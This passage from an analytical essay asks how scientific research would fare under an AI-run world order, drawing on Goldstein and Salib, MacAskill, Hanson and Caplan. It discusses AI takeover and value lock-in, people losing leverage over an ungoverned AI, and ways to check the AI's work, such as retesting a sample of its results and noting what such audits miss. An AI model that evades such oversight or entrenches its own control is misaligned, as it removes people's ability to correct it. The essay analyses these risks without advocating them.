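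Forecasts make a fairer test because nobody knows the answers yet. An AI-run order could publish its predictions for thousands of experiments before anyone ran them, and outsiders could score its accuracy. This would work well for experiments that take a few months. But some disputes, like the one over whether continents move, last for decades, and an excellent record on short questions might be little evidence of how well the AI would judge those. AI overturned expert opinion in mathematics in 2026, but a computer could check those proofs.

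*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy in a future with advanced AI, raises a different objection. It follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in distinguishing between pooling information and drawing it out of people. AI may become very good at pooling information. But much of what workers and consumers know is tacit. They cannot easily put it into words, and they reveal it only through their choices. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, some of this information does not exist until people have to choose.

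Their subject is the economy, but scientists have tacit knowledge too. An experimenter may suspect that an odd reading matters without being able to say why, and she shows how strongly she believes it by giving up two years to pursue it. An AI that judged only written proposals would miss this. It could avoid the problem by letting experienced scientists choose some of their own projects, which would mean trusting their judgement when it could not follow their reasons.

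### Competition inside a single order

A benevolent AI that recognised its own limits could create rivals for itself. It could divide the research budget among ten funds, each run by an AI that a different team had trained on different data. It could pay one laboratory to support a theory and another to refute it, much as Kurchatov gave similar tasks to two groups in the Soviet atomic project. It could also award some of the money by lottery.

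A lottery selects proposals at random, so its choices don't reflect blind spots that other judges may share. Suppose that each year an AI rejects a chemist's proposal and a lottery then funds 5% of the rejected proposals. Her chance of being funded would be 40% within ten years and 64% within twenty, instead of zero.

But most of the winners would be bad ideas. In the earlier example of judges, the AI rejected about 360 bad ideas for every good one it missed. If each failed trial cost 1 unit, a lottery among the rejected ideas would break even only if each good one were worth about 360 units, rather than 100. A lottery makes most sense where trials are cheap or where the AI tends to miss the best ideas.

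Goldstein and Salib give another reason why a well-informed planner might choose competition. They imagine a superintelligent AI that wants to maximise welfare in a world where nothing remains to be invented and information is no longer a problem. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The planner could at most reach a similar result with fewer resources.

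This argument applies better to ordinary goods such as bread than to basic research. The theorem behind it assumes that buyers and sellers receive the benefits and bear the costs of what they trade, while most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people who never paid for it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this and suggest subsidies, patents or prizes. But somebody has to decide who receives a subsidy, and if one authority decides for everyone, scientists again depend on a single patron. Their argument about innovation is more useful here. In a competitive market, firms that innovate make profits and replace firms that stagnate. Research funds inside an AI-run order would need a similar way to grow or fail that did not depend on the central AI's approval.

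The main weakness of competition created by a central authority is that the authority can also end it. Soviet leaders staged debates and then announced the winner, and a benevolent AI could do the same for kinder reasons. To support its opponents, it would have to spend money every year on work it believed was wrong. In a pandemic, that money could save people who would otherwise die within weeks. The AI would have a good reason to divert the money, and after the pandemic there would be another urgent use for it.

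Goldstein and Salib describe a similar problem in politics, using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When the rich fear a revolution, they may promise to share their wealth, but the poor know the rich can break that promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor a vote makes the promise believable because a vote is hard to take back.

A young scientist considering twenty years of work on an unpopular theory has the same reason for doubt. She needs to know her fund will keep its money if the central AI changes its mind. The AI could give the fund an endowment, its own computers and the protection of courts the AI does not control. Each would make the competition more reliable and the order less of a single authority.

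Rival funds' access to AI would also depend on who owned it. Goldstein and Salib distinguish a world with one dominant AI that belongs to the government from worlds in which several companies compete, cheap models do most of the valuable work, or billions of AI agents own themselves. If the government owned the only powerful AI, rival funds would need its permission to use it. In the other worlds, a fund could buy what it needed from someone other than the government.

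AI may also be able to bind itself in ways that people cannot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that groups with different values could strike a bargain and build AI systems whose goals reflect it. By the same method, designers could give a governing AI a permanent goal of funding work it disagrees with.

The philosopher William MacAskill has called the general difficulty a paradox, because a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that this solution is itself a danger. He expects values to converge much faster if a central power regulates competition than if competition is unregulated. A rule protecting disagreement would at least have to be very simple, such as a fixed share of the budget, so that the authority could not reinterpret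 it whenever it disliked the result.

Protected rivals also have to make different mistakes. Today's models from different companies give surprisingly similar answers, and ten funds whose systems had learned from the same journals might all reject the same chemist. Each fund could train its system on the results of the projects it had backed, so that the systems' experience gradually diverged. But the funds would still need to read each other's findings, which the Yuan dynasty's two bureaux of astronomy did not do.

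### Nowhere else to go

If a worldwide order turned down a physicist, they would have no other country to try. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues more generally that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it.

Other countries also show people what they are missing. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy partly by arguing that voters do not have to know which policy is best, only notice that things are going badly and remove the government. This works for a famine or a lost war but works poorly for research, because people cannot notice that they lack a new drug unless patients abroad are already taking it.

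The economist Bryan Caplan has examined how long a bad world order might last. In a 2005 Econlib post, he pointed out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thought the problem was succession. A regime that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and some of them lose faith in the system. Shulman gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible.

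Caplan therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession and any move towards world government. In another Econlib post (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

He was writing about cruel governments, but changes of leader have also helped science recover from foolish ones, as Khrushchev's fall helped Soviet genetics. An AI would not have to retire or die, so science under its rule might not get that chance to recover.

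Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve detailed goals without losing any information. They think an institution based on such AI could pursue those goals for millions of years or longer if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), MacAskill lists such institutions, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among several possible causes of very long-lasting change. He is not very confident that any of this will happen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

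Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has had the uncontested economic and military dominance that this scenario requires. They also doubt that the members of a pluralist society would agree to create such an institution, since elections and the separation of powers exist largely to prevent that. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the more sinister version, rates it as less urgent than some other dangers because a regime would have to succeed at several unlikely steps. These are good reasons to think that a permanent world order is improbable, but they are less relevant to what science would be like if one existed.

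Hanson's objections apply even then. He points out that immortality does not make values stable. Cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly, and software can be copied forever but still decays as people modify it. An AI-run order might therefore drift, but random drift could replace an old mistake with a new one instead of correcting it.

The lock-in argument is also about goals, not scientific beliefs. An AI could keep the goal of helping people for a million years and still change its mind about a theory whenever new evidence appeared. Science would be in more danger if the designers also fixed how the AI decides what counts as evidence or which research is too risky. They might well do so with good intentions, for example by permanently banning a field that looked deadly in 2030. The ban would then remain even after someone found a way to do the research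 safely.

The 2026 defenders of concentrated power accept some of these dangers but still consider concentrated power the least bad option. They expect advanced AI to help people design new weapons and still more capable AI. If millions of people had such systems, the most vicious might attack first, and nobody could prepare a defence against every possible weapon. Preventing this would require close surveillance of laboratories and computers everywhere, which would itself concentrate power. The defenders therefore expect the world to end up with a dominant power either way, and they would rather it happened without a war. They admit that a cruel person might gain control, and some would prefer to slow AI development.

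The argument holds only if a good ruler is likely to emerge. Goldstein and Salib give an example in which a small group with good morals seizes power to build a society worth 50% of the best possible future. If the attempt has a 20% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, its expected value is 10%. An ordinary liberal society certain to achieve 45% is a much better choice. Their numbers are invented, and someone who expects distributed AI to end in disaster would give the liberal society a far lower figure.

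Even if the defenders are right about weapons, they have not shown that one authority should control all of science. An order could keep a monopoly on force and still leave decisions about astronomy, paleontology and most of medicine to thousands of independent funders. The authority could close those funders at any time, but it would have little security reason to do so. Subjects such as virology would be harder, because the authority could claim that almost any experiment affected security.

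### If AI makes the discoveries

Suppose an AI-run order works well and its machines discover far more than people ever did. Whether it matters that people make few of the discoveries depends on what people want science for.

Patients mostly want the total amount of discovery to be as large as possible. *The AI takeover* (2025), a philosophical essay about a central AI that carries out its own decisions, suggests that such an AI might pursue only knowledge with a foreseeable use, because it might lack the general curiosity that people sometimes have. A benevolent AI would have some reason to study distant galaxies if people enjoyed learning about them, but curiosity about questions nobody has thought of yet is harder to replace. The essay also suggests that an AI might be more persistent than people, who could lose interest in science or become afraid of it, and that in the sciences, unlike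 the arts, one mind might do as well as many, although independent criticism is important at present.

Human achievement is a separate good. The essay argues that people value belonging to a living tradition of discovery, and that past human discoveries would gradually become "intellectual fossils" once AI had moved far beyond them. This would be a real loss, though most people would experience it indirectly, since fewer than one person in five hundred works as a researcher today. Some might think the loss is justified. The essay notes that an AI could argue that disappointed people living in excellent conditions are better off than proud people who are poorer.

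The essay also points out that any sufficiently advanced AI would push people out of the front line of science, whether or not it governed them. If the comparison assumes the same technology with or without AI rule, most of this loss doesn't count against AI rule. A governing AI could reduce the loss by leaving some problems for people to solve. This would do little harm in pure mathematics, and chess players still enjoy a game that computers play far better. Leaving people to find a cancer drug on their own would be much harder to justify.

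People also need scientific understanding to check their rulers, and a smaller human share in science could do the most damage here. *The AI takeover* warns that people who start out free to reject an AI's advice may come to accept it routinely, until the adviser is in effect the government. Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that reflects for the equivalent of millions of years and reaches conclusions that no human accepts. People could be forced to obey, or the AI could argue its case in public like everyone else and perhaps fail to persuade them. A scientific finding that nobody could follow would create the same choice. If an AI said that a common food additive was causing dementia, people who could not examine the evidence would have to take its word or ignore a warning that might be true.

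People could check the AI's work without keeping pace with it by retesting a random sample of its results. If 1% of its published results were wrong and human scientists retested 300 of them, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.1% were wrong, the chance would be 26%. A fairly small group could therefore detect widespread carelessness, provided that it had its own laboratories and could understand the work. But it would probably miss a single false theory that the AI used to decide what everybody else should study. A theory used in this way did most of the damage to Soviet biology.

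The group would also need some way to make the government listen. Soviet physicists could shield colleagues and oppose Lysenko because the state needed them. Carvalho warns that AI could end such dependence, because a country's innovation and military strength would no longer be tied to its population. He adds that elites might then lose interest in public education. A benevolent AI would presumably keep schools open for the pupils' own good, but it would not need the scientists those schools produced.

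Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues raised the related concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent their citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory behind this concern describes states that live on income from outside the domestic economy, such as oil states in the Gulf. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would still need their cooperation, because they could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still answers to its voters.

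This reply works only if citizens own the machines or can vote the government out. If an AI controlled its own computers and never faced an election, scientists who found a serious error could publish it but could not make the AI act on it.
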